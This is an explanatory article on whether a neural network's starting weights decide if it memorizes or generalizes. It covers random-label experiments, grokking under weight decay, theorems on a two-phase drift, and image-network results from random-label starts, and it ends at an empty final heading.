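# Does the starting point of training decide whether a neural network memorizes or generalizes?

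## Memorizing, generalizing, and what a starting point is

Training can lead a neural network to generalize, meaning it learns the pattern behind its training examples and does well on new examples of the same kind, or to memorize, meaning it only stores the examples. Both kinds of solution can fit the training examples perfectly, and for a large network both exist for the same data. Training starts from an initial setting of the network, usually a random one, and moves away from it in small steps. Researchers disagree about how far that starting point determines which kind of solution the network reaches. The question also bears on path dependence, the degree to which a finished model's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. Path dependence in turn affects how well anyone can predict that behaviour.

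### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the colour values of a picture's pixels and outputs a score for each possible label. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of any such system: an architecture (the form of the function), data, a loss to minimize, and a learning rule, which includes the choice of initial weights.

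Much of the experimental work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 and hold back 10,000 for testing. Test accuracy is the share of held-back images that the network labels correctly, and random guessing scores about 10%. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training images. It falls to zero or nearly zero when the network fits them all.

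Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the training loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch, say 128 images, instead of all 50,000. Each step therefore takes less computation but is noisy, since every batch gives a slightly different gradient. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Many recipes add momentum, which carries part of each step, commonly 90%, over into the next, so the steps get longer while the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

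### Why there are many perfect fits

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) uses a model small enough to check by hand. It has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two input numbers. The task is addition, and the only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. The model fits that example whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, so (1, 1), (0, 2), (5, −3) and infinitely many other pairs fit.

The pair (1, 1) adds any two numbers correctly. It is a generalizing solution, meaning weights that fit the training examples and also do well on new ones. The pair (0, 2) ignores the first number and doubles the second, so it gives 10 for 3 + 5. It is a memorizing solution, meaning weights that fit every training example but do poorly on new examples of the same task.

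The perfect fits form a straight line when plotted with w₁ and w₂ as axes, because one constraint on two weights leaves one direction free. With three weights and one example, they form a plane. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves more generally that with n weights and d training points, where n is larger than d, the perfect fits usually form a surface of n − d dimensions. If the network has several outputs, each output on each example adds a constraint. Even so, a CIFAR-10 network with ten outputs and 1.65 million weights has more than a million free directions by this count.

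The zero-loss set contains all the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. It can be curved, and it may consist of several separate pieces. For example, one of Musat's toy losses is (y − x²)², where x and y are the weights, and its zero-loss set is a parabola. Moving the weights along the zero-loss set doesn't change the training loss, but *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out that it may change the network's predictions on unseen inputs.

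### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image networks can also fit their training data without generalizing, as in the example of addition, which may look contrived. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained as before, with the same step sizes and schedule. The pictures no longer had any connection to their labels, so a network could fit the training set only by memorizing it.

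A small version of Inception, a convolutional image network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing would give. On the true labels, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test images. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units also fit the true labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was only 50.51%. Perfect training accuracy therefore went with very different test accuracies. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, and the networks could also fit images made of noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception fit 95.20% of the random labels, though Zhang and colleagues had not tuned anything for the purpose.

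The result was a problem for classical learning theory. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new data, provided the class of available functions has limited capacity, which roughly means limited flexibility to fit arbitrary data. A class that can fit 50,000 random labels is too flexible for the guarantee to be useful at that amount of data, so a perfect fit alone is no evidence of generalization.

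Fitting random labels doesn't show that a network can memorize the *true* labels without generalizing, because random labels leave nothing to generalize to. A small change to the experiment can show this. The network is trained on all 60,000 images, with true labels on the 50,000 training images and random labels on the 10,000 test images. If it is large enough to fit them all, it will be perfect on the original training set and no better than chance on the test images. Zhang and colleagues mention this trick for linear models, but it doesn't depend on linearity. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones, and found solutions that fit the true labels but generalized poorly, without training on the test images.

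Memorizing solutions therefore exist for ordinary data, and ordinary training mostly misses them.

### Regularization, and lazy and rich training

Regularization is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Weight decay, the most common explicit form, shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, both ordinary values, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies every weight by 0.99995 and then adds the update from the data. A weight that received no update from the data would lose about 40% of its size in 10,000 steps, or about 26 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. With plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights (an L2 penalty) to the loss. In the addition model, the squared size is 4 for (0, 2) and 2 for (1, 1), so weight decay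 favours the pair that adds correctly. Musat's run started at (−1, 1), came close to (0, 2) within about ten steps, and then took a few hundred more to drift to roughly (1, 1). This is a small-scale example of grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted the training data.

Data augmentation, another explicit form of regularization, adds altered copies of the training examples. For example, a mirrored or slightly cropped photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat". Training on these copies favours functions that give the same output despite such changes. Regularization can also be implicit: the step size and the noise from random batches favour some solutions even without a penalty in the loss.

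Zhang and colleagues found that explicit regularization helped only moderately. Weight decay and random cropping together raised their small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, and they concluded that such methods are unlikely to be the fundamental reason networks generalize. But all of those runs began from ordinary random weights, so they don't show how much regularization matters to a network with a worse starting point.

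Training runs also differ in how much they change the network's internal features, the quantities that its middle layers compute from an input. In the lazy regime the features hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model on top of fixed features. In the rich regime training reorganizes the features to suit the task. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy regime to a material under a small force, which stretches but keeps its internal structure, and the rich regime to a material under a large force, whose structure changes. In their example, a network with 200 hidden units is trained to imitate one with three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights have to grow a good deal to compensate, and they gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When they multiply the output by 30, the weights barely move, though the loss still drops.

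Similarly, large initial weights tend to lead to lazy training and small ones to rich training. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two, where a network's position depends on both the overall scale of the weights and their relative scale in different layers.

### Three senses of "starting point"

The starting point is the setting of the weights at the first step of the training run in question. Experiments on its influence change different things about it, and the addition model shows how the differences play out. On the example 1 + 1 = 2 the slopes for the two weights are always equal, so plain gradient descent without weight decay adds the same amount to both until they sum to 2. The gap between them never changes. The end of training then follows from the start by simple arithmetic:

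| Start (w₁, w₂) | Where the start comes from | End of training | Answer to 3 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | a random draw | (0, 2) | 10 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | the same draw at a tenth of the scale | (0.9, 1.1) | 8.2 |
| (0.5, −0.3) | another random draw | (1.4, 0.6) | 7.2 |
| (0, 2) | earlier training on a different task | (0, 2) | 10 |

Scale is the size of the random starting weights, usually stated as a standard deviation. The top two rows differ only in scale, and training from the smaller scale ends much closer to correct addition. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) vary this scale from 0.1 to 2.5 in image networks and hold the rest of the training recipe fixed.

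Location is where earlier training has left the weights. Suppose the model in the last row was first trained to double its second input. It already fits 1 + 1 = 2 when the new run begins, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. A warm start, which begins a new run from weights trained earlier on part of the data or on other data, changes the location. So does the random-label start that Liu and colleagues used.

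The random seed is the number that initializes a computer's random number generator. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds draw different starting weights of the same typical size, as in the first and third rows. In most set-ups, they also see the training examples in a different order. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained sets of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 from independent random starts. With true labels, the networks largely agreed on both the training images and new ones. With random labels, they came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but disagreed more and more on new images as each grew more confident. So how much the seed matters can depend on whether the labels follow a pattern.

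Writers often confuse the three senses and so draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Liu and colleagues remark that networks from independent random starts tend to generalize about equally well. That is a fact about seeds, and it doesn't show that location is harmless, because a random draw will practically never produce weights that already encode 50,000 wrong labels. Likewise, if a network fails to generalize after starting from weights trained on random labels, that doesn't show that ordinary training depends on a lucky draw.

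### Three candidate answers

One answer is that the starting point decides, because training settles on a perfect fit close to where it began, so a run that begins near memorizing solutions ends in one. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues propose that the loss landscape decides instead, because among the weight settings that fit the training data, generalizing ones fill so much more of the space than memorizing ones that almost any way of finding a perfect fit will find one that generalizes. Das and colleagues hold that the training recipe, meaning the step size, batch noise, weight decay and choice of optimizer, determines how long the starting weights matter. Their influence fades quickly under some recipes and hardly at all under others.

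The addition model cannot illustrate the landscape answer, called the volume hypothesis, because the model's correct solution is a single point on an endless line. In a large network, the argument rests on redundancy. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows that, for one common type of network, a large network can reproduce the function of a much smaller one in an enormous number of ways. A simple function can therefore occupy a large share of the perfect fits.

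These answers lead to different expectations. If the starting point determines the outcome, a network placed on a memorizing solution should stay near it however long it trains. If the training recipe determines the outcome, the same network should leave under some recipes and not others, after a time that depends on their settings. The landscape answer is mainly about networks whose weights are chosen at random. Those that happen to fit the training data should also do well on new data, without any gradient descent. This could be true even if a training run that starts in a bad place stays there for a very long time.

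## What can be proved in simple models

In some models, a few lines of algebra describe the whole course of training, so we can determine exactly whether training gets stuck at a memorizing solution or eventually leaves it. In a linear model with more weights than examples, training stays stuck unless there is weight decay, and the time it takes to leave the memorizing solution is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. Theorems extend part of this result to much larger models, but they don't settle whether the final weights generalize, because that depends on the task.

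### A linear model with one training example

Musat extends the addition model to three numbers. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the true rule has the weights (1, 1, 1). If training starts at (5, −1, 2), the output on the training example is initially 6, which is 3 too high. As in the addition model, gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount, and it stops at (4, −2, 1). The model now fits its example perfectly, but it gives 4 for 1 + 0 + 0 and −1 for 2 + 5 + 1.

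To see why, split the start into two parts:

(5, −1, 2) = (2, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 0)

The part (2, 2, 2) points in the same direction as the training input, and training corrects it to (1, 1, 1). The leftover (3, −3, 0) adds 3 − 3 + 0 = 0 to the output on the training example, so it doesn't affect the training loss and gradient descent never changes it. More generally, a linear model with m weights and n examples keeps its starting values in at least m − n directions, which is most of them in a large model.

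The effect of weight decay is easiest to calculate for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps. The weights then move continuously, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Take half the squared error as the loss and add the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the strength of weight decay and ‖w‖ is the norm, or length, of the list of weights, so that ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. The weights then follow the equation

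dw/dt = −(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)(1, 1, 1) − λw

The data term has no component along the leftover, so only weight decay shrinks it. After time t, the leftover is e^(−λt)(3, −3, 0). The part along (1, 1, 1) approaches its final value much faster, at the rate 3 + λ. With λ = 0.01, reducing the error in that part a hundredfold takes ln(100)/3.01, or about 1.5 time units. Reducing the leftover by the same factor takes ln(100)/0.01, or about 460. With a step size of 0.1, these reductions take roughly 13 and 4,600 steps.

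| Time | Weights | Output on (1, 1, 1) | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −1, 2) | 6 | 21 |
| 2 | (3.94, −1.94, 1.00) | 2.997 | 17.3 |
| 100 | (2.10, −0.11, 1.00) | 2.990 | 2.4 |
| 230 | (1.30, 0.70, 1.00) | 2.990 | 0.18 |
| 460 | (1.03, 0.97, 1.00) | 2.990 | 0.002 |

The last column assumes that new inputs are three independent draws from a standard normal distribution. By time 2 the training error has almost vanished, but the test error has hardly moved. The test error then takes hundreds of time units to follow, so this model groks with only three weights. Weight decay also shrinks the useful part a little, so the weights settle at 0.9967 instead of 1.

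With weak weight decay, the final weights barely depend on the start. Every run ends close to (1, 1, 1), the point that a run from (0, 0, 0) would reach directly without weight decay, since it has no leftover. The scale of the start affects only the length of the delay, and only weakly. A start ten times as large has a leftover of (30, −30, 0), which takes another ln(10)/λ, or 230 time units, to shrink to the same size. The strength of weight decay matters far more. Halving λ doubles the delay, and at λ = 0 the memorizing solution is permanent.

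### A product of two weights

Networks with several layers multiply weights together. The simplest model that does so has the output abx, where a and b are weights and x is the input. Das and colleagues use it, with the loss (abx − y)², to show how training can preserve a trace of the start. Under gradient flow without weight decay, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga, where g = 2x(abx − y)

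Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate −2gab, so their difference a² − b², called the imbalance, keeps its starting value throughout training.

For the single example x = 1, y = 4, the perfect fits form the curve ab = 4. A run from (8, 7) starts with an imbalance of 64 − 49 = 15 and ends at (4, 1), where the imbalance is still 16 − 1 = 15. A run from (3, 3) has no imbalance and ends at (2, 2). The squared norms of the two endpoints are 17 and 8. In general, the final squared norm is √(D² + 4p²), where D is the imbalance and p is the final product ab.

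Both runs have nonetheless learned the same function, 4x, so their outputs are identical for every input. The starting point clearly affects only the norms of the weights. In the linear model, it affected both the weights and the outputs.

Weight decay shrinks the imbalance at the rate 2λ, so after time t it is e^(−2λt) times its starting value. With λ = 0.01, a run that has reached (4, 1) moves along the curve towards (2, 2), and its imbalance falls a hundredfold in about 230 time units. The product stays within about 0.005 of 4 throughout, so the function barely changes even though the weights move a lot. Finite steps also reduce the imbalance, since one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies it by 1 − η²g². This factor is very close to 1 for small steps and equals 1 once the fit is perfect. Das and colleagues use similar calculations to estimate how quickly image networks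 lose the influence of their starting scale.

The product model is a special case because its one example determines its one product. If a model has more products than examples, the starting point can also affect the function it learns.

### The two-phase theorem

In both models, training with weak weight decay first reaches a perfect fit and then drifts among perfect fits towards smaller weights. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that a large class of models behaves this way. They consider any sufficiently smooth training loss F and the flow

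dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

from a fixed start w₀, and ask what happens as λ becomes very small. Write Φ(w₀) for the point at which the flow without weight decay would come to rest.

In the fast phase, the run with weight decay stays close to the run without it. Over any fixed length of time, the gap between the two shrinks to zero as λ does. The weights therefore arrive near Φ(w₀), which in a large network is usually a point of the zero-loss set. The slow phase takes place at times of order 1/λ. From Φ(w₀), the weights now move along the set, at each moment in the direction that reduces their norm fastest without leaving it. With time measured in units of 1/λ, as s = λt, the limiting path satisfies

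dw/ds = −P(w)w

where P(w) keeps only the component that runs along the set. In the three-weight model, P removes the part along (1, 1, 1), and the equation gives the exponential decay of the leftover.

Musat independently proved a very similar result and shows why the loss doesn't interfere with the drift. Close to the zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss is nearly perpendicular to the set, so it corrects movement away from the set but has almost no effect along it. Weight decay acts both across and along the set, but only its effect along the set can accumulate. Musat also proved that a run starting on the set stays within any chosen distance of it if λ is small enough. In small networks that learned modular addition, the weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely during the grokking stage.

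The theorem of Boursier and colleagues assumes that the set the weights reach is a smooth surface of local minima, and that the loss curves upwards away from this surface at no less than some minimum rate. This excludes networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, because their loss has kinks. The flow without weight decay must also stay bounded. It doesn't in classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can usually lower this loss further by scaling up its weights, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover standard image classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly.

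Boursier and colleagues tested the theory on matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from some of its entries. Their table had 20 rows and 20 columns and a rank of 3, meaning that every row was a mixture of the same three underlying rows. They trained the model on half the entries. It represented the table as a product of two smaller matrices, with room for ten underlying rows. With λ = 0.001, the training loss dropped to nearly zero by about time 1. All but three of the components began to shrink around time 100, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true table. The researchers also found a similar delay in a ReLU network with 100 hidden units, trained on ten points from a function made of three such units. The behaviour therefore seems to extend somewhat beyond the proof's assumptions.

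This theorem falls short of proving grokking in two ways. First, it concerns only optimization and doesn't show that test error falls as the norm does. Smaller norms often go with better generalization, but Boursier and colleagues rely on other work for this. Second, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the drift ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm. It shows only that the weights approach points where no small movement along the set of perfect fits would reduce the norm to first order. Such a point can be the one with the smallest norm on the whole set, the one with the smallest norm in its neighbourhood, or a saddle, from which some paths lead to smaller norms.

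On a curved set, this can make the end point depend on the starting point again. For example, the curve ab = 4 has two branches, and a run that starts with two negative weights ends near (−2, −2) instead of (2, 2), though both points give the same function. But the theorem doesn't rule out a set with several resting points that give different functions, only some of which generalize. The starting point could then decide whether the network generalizes, even with weight decay and unlimited training time. Boursier and colleagues proved that if the drift leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, a run with small enough λ stays near that minimum permanently. Weight decay therefore makes memorization temporary only if the drift along the set leads to a solution that generalizes.

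### Bounds on the delay in ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) closed the first gap for one class of models by proving that a model fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time afterwards, and eventually generalizes. The setting is ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. The model multiplies each of m fixed features of the input by a weight and adds the results. It has n training examples, fewer than m, and the true rule is also a linear function of the features. The starting weights are random draws with variance ν².

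The proof uses the same split as the three-weight example. The training data determine the part of the weights that lies in the directions they cover, and this part converges quickly. The rest starts out with a squared length of about (m − n)ν², and each step multiplies it by only 1 − ηλ. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at most c. With high probability,

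t₁ ≤ n ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖)²)] / (4ηλ)

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, θ* is the vector of true weights, and b is an upper limit on the length of any input's feature vector. Among the directions the examples span, μ measures how well they cover the one they cover least, and σ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction. The strength of weight decay appears only in the denominator of the bound on t₂, so the delay grows without limit as weight decay is reduced toward zero. The starting variance appears inside a logarithm, as the calculation with (30, −30, 0) suggests.

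To test the bounds, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples with 1,000 normally distributed features, true weights of length 1, a step size of 1 and λ = 0.0001. For these values, the formulas predict that the model will fit the training data within about 1,500 steps and perform well on test data no earlier than about step 12,000. When they varied the settings one at a time, the measured times followed the predicted trends. Weaker weight decay delayed generalization, a smaller training set sped up fitting, and the number of features made little difference.

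Xu and colleagues counted a test error below 0.01 as good performance, but with these inputs, a model that always answers zero has an average squared error of only 0.001. A run therefore passes as soon as it has lost most of its starting weights, whether or not it has learned the rule. The experiment supports the predicted timing but gives no evidence that the model learned the rule. The theorem does cover learning, but the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε² and to the fourth power of the length of θ*. With that many examples, a rule with small weights that fits the training data must also do well on new data.

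Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a ReLU network on a task where the right answer was always zero. The network's delays depended on the settings in much the same way, though no proof covers this case.

### The older lazy-to-rich theorems

According to earlier theory, the delay occurs because a network first fits the data in the lazy regime, where it often generalizes poorly, and generalizes later, when training enters the rich regime. Boursier and colleagues attribute this explanation to both Lyu and colleagues (2023) and Kumar and colleagues (2024).

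Lyu and colleagues studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They proved that if such a network starts from very large weights and trains with very weak weight decay, it first approaches the lazy solution and later makes a sharp transition towards a rich one. The proof requires the starting scale to grow to infinity while the weight decay falls to zero at a matching rate. It also shows only that training reaches the weaker kind of resting point described above, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that the final network generalizes. The two-phase theorem doesn't need a large start and describes the path between the two solutions, but it makes stronger assumptions about the shape of the loss.

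Grokking doesn't require a change of regime. Ridge regression has fixed features, so it can never enter the rich regime, yet it still generalizes late. It is harder to prove that a change of regime can be sufficient. Xu and colleagues tried a two-layer network and found it difficult to show even that test performance stays poor after the network fits the training data. This is because each hidden unit moves very little in the lazy regime, but many small movements can together produce the right function.

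Researchers also disagree about whether grokking needs weight decay. Kumar and colleagues stress that it doesn't. Lyu and colleagues found that without it the transition tends to come much later and to be less sharp. Boursier and colleagues accept that classifiers can grok without weight decay, because gradient descent on a classification loss keeps changing the weights after every label is right. They write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur without it in regression. But Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Levi and colleagues (2024) of grokking in linear regression without weight decay, with about as many features as examples. A delay is possible there because an error in a direction that the examples cover only weakly adds little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly. The same error can add much more to the loss on new inputs. This kind of delay ends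 without weight decay because the training data contain the information needed to correct the error. The leftover (3, −3, 0) remains without weight decay, because the one example carries no information about it.

### When the smallest norm is the wrong solution

Weight decay can remove the effect of the starting point and still leave a model that memorizes, because it moves the weights towards a small norm whatever the task. In the addition example, the true rule happened to be the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Suppose instead that the true rule is "three times the first number", with weights (3, 0, 0), and the training example is the input (2, 1, 1) with the answer 6. The weights (2, 1, 1) also fit, since 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Their squared norm is 6, the smallest of any perfect fit, while the true rule's is 9. Weak weight decay therefore takes every start to about (2, 1, 1). The model then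 answers about 2 for the input (0, 1, 1), where the right answer is 0.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) proved a general version. If a linear model has fewer examples than weights, the solution that weight decay favours misses at least the part of the true weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. In the small example that part is (1, −1, −1), the difference between (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1). This is consistent with the ridge-regression theorem, which requires enough examples that the missing part has little effect on typical outputs.

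An L1 penalty can recover the true rule instead. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalizing it favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. The norm is 3 for (3, 0, 0) and 4 for (2, 1, 1), so the penalty selects the true rule, (3, 0, 0). The data still have to be informative enough. In the earlier example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the weights (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 3, so the penalty cannot separate them.

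Notsawo and colleagues tried both penalties on a problem with 100 weights, only five of them nonzero, and 30 examples. With a weak L1 penalty, the model fitted the data early and found the true weights much later. With weight decay and large starting weights, the test error also fell abruptly long after the fit, but it levelled off without the model finding the true weights. They call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase they take from Levi and colleagues. A late drop in test error may therefore mean only that the network has lost the random part of its starting weights, not that it has reached a generalizing solution.

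Notsawo and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of penalties and not only L2, the second phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is the strength of the penalty. The proof requires a condition on the loss near the start. Whether this phase improves the test error depends on whether the penalty suits the task. In their modular-addition runs with an L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose as the network generalized.

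The architecture matters as much as the penalty, because it determines which solutions have a small norm. In matrix completion, if every entry of the table is a separate weight, an unseen entry has no effect on the training loss, so weight decay shrinks it to zero. When Boursier and colleagues wrote the table as a product of two matrices, weight decay recovered the missing entries. The reason can be seen in the product model, where the smallest value of a² + b² among all pairs with ab = p is 2|p|, so an L2 penalty on the factors acts as an L1 penalty on the product. If each weight in the sparse example were a product of two factors, the perfect fit with the smallest norm would become (3, 0, 0).

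For such products, the scale of the starting weights can also change the function the model learns. Notsawo and colleagues found that, in the sparse problem, products of two or more factors could learn the sparse rule without any penalty if the starting weights were small. From large starting weights, models with more than two factors grokked with a little weight decay. With a single layer, no starting scale could replace the L1 penalty.

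### A theory of shells and a core

*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a drift towards smaller norms to Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The paper describes the space of weights as nested regions around the origin. Random starts lie in a thin outer shell, because the squares of many independent random numbers add up to nearly the same total every time. With a million weights drawn from a normal distribution with equal variance, the squared norm typically varies by only about 0.14%. A shell of memorizing solutions lies inside this outer shell and surrounds a core of generalizing ones. Training with an L2 penalty moves the weights inwards through these regions.

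The delay is then the time that the weights need to shrink from the memorizing shell to the edge of the core. To leading order, Luo and colleagues obtain

steps ≈ (s/(ηλ)) ln(ρ_M/ρ_G)

where ρ_M and ρ_G are the norms at which training first reaches each region, and s accounts for Adam's rescaling of the gradients. Apart from s, this is the time that any quantity takes to shrink from ρ_M to ρ_G at the rate λ, as the leftover does in the linear model.

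The derivation is approximate because it assumes small steps and large batches. It also treats the gradient noise late in training as equal in all directions, which Luo and colleagues observed in their runs but did not prove. They tested the formulas on two tasks, addition modulo 127 and the composition of permutations of five objects, with ten runs for each setting. The measured delays followed the predicted curves, but some constants in the formulas depend on the task, so the delays match the shape of the curves more than their exact height.

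The order of the regions also depends on the task. In the sparse example with separate weights, the generalizing solution (3, 0, 0) has a squared norm of 9, while the memorizing solution (2, 1, 1) has a squared norm of only 6. A run that starts from large weights and shrinks them steadily can therefore pass the norm of the generalizing solution before reaching the memorizing one.

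## Experiments that begin from a network trained on random labels

In the simple models, a run without regularization stays at the memorizing solution it reaches first. To test whether image networks behave the same way, Liu and colleagues trained them from deliberately bad starting points. They built each starting point from the training images without their true labels, then trained on the true labels as usual. Starting from a known bad solution would have proved little, since a network that already fits the training data perfectly has no errors for training to correct.

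### Building the random-label start

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make several copies of every training image.
2. In each copy, set a random share of the pixels to zero, for example 10%.
3. Give every copy its own random label.
4. Train a network from ordinary random weights until it fits all these labels.
5. Switch to the original images with their true labels, and train again.

Two copies of the same cat picture that differ only in a few blank pixels will usually have different labels. The network can fit both only by reacting strongly to tiny differences. Using more copies harmed later training with plain SGD more, steeply at first and then more slowly, but the starting network also took more computation to produce.

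Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to the convolutional networks VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the larger CINIC-10, and a subset of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They ran each combination with five random seeds. For the second round of training, they compared plain SGD with a full recipe that adds random crops and flips, weight decay and momentum. Both used batches of 128. On CIFAR, both used a step size of 0.1 for 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

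Nearly all the networks fitted the true labels perfectly, and they took about as long from a random-label start as from random initialization. The random-label start lowered test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points with plain SGD but made almost no difference with the full recipe.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem, separating two distant clusters of 50 points each. The boundary it learned from a random start was far from both clusters. The network also separated the clusters from a random-label start, but the boundary was contorted and ran close to some of the points. The image networks had a similar weakness after a random-label start and plain SGD, when small, deliberate changes to the pixels more easily caused them to misclassify images.

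### Which parts of the recipe repair the damage

Liu and colleagues tried every combination of the three additions for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. All the runs ended with at least 99.99% training accuracy, so the test accuracies below are for networks that fit the training data equally well. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start | Gap |
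|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Even the worst result, 56.0%, is far above the 10% expected from guessing. A network first trained on random labels therefore learns a good deal about the true classes, but with plain SGD its final accuracy is nearly 29 points lower than that of a network that fits the same data from a random start.

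Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate benefit from regularization in networks that started from random weights. In the random-label experiments, the full recipe adds about 10 points when training starts from random weights and 39 when it starts from a network trained on random labels.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization is far more important than researchers had thought. The momentum result doesn't fit this conclusion well, because momentum adds no penalty to the loss and no new training examples, yet on its own it closes the gap better than either weight decay or augmentation. They also write that no single addition restores the accuracy the network reaches from a random start. That is true of augmentation and weight decay, but with momentum the remaining gap is about as large as the variation between runs. Results with weight decay alone varied much more, by a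 reported 3.7 points around an average of 83.2%.

The experiment shows that SGD without these additions can reach a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalizes poorly, and can stay there for hundreds of epochs. It is not evidence that ordinary training ever starts from such a point, and warm starts on real labels are a more realistic way to get a bad starting point. The experiment also doesn't show that the network would stay there permanently, because the step size fell a hundredfold during the run, which left the weights little chance to move late in training.

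### How far the weights move

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during training. They divided the length of the change by the length of the final weights, so a value of 1 means the change is as large as the final weights. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, the distance was 0.95 from a random start to a fit of the true labels, and 0.87 from a random start to a fit of the random labels. It was only 0.21 from the random-label start to a fit of the true labels.

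A network that has just learned random labels gets about 90% of the true labels wrong, yet a perfect fit to the true labels lies close by. Plain SGD finds this fit and stops, as expected if training settles near its starting point. The DenseNet40 results are a partial check on this explanation. DenseNet40 moved further from its random-label starts than the other networks, by 0.35 to 0.54, and lost less test accuracy.

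With the full recipe, the distance was 12.4 from the random-label start and 3.9 from the random start. Liu and colleagues interpret the larger number as a sign that the network escaped the bad region. But the measure divides by the length of the final weights, so a distance of 12.4 requires starting weights at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones. Much of the distance therefore comes from the weights shrinking, which by itself needn't change what a network has learned.

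The linear model gives a rough estimate of how much weight decay should remove. With this schedule and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, any part of the starting weights that training on the data never corrects would shrink to about 4% of its original size by the end of training. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective step about ten times as large, so almost nothing would remain. This agrees with the finding that weight decay alone repairs the network incompletely, while weight decay and momentum together repair it almost completely. The linear model can't explain why momentum works without weight decay.

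### Why plain SGD stops, and how label noise restarts it

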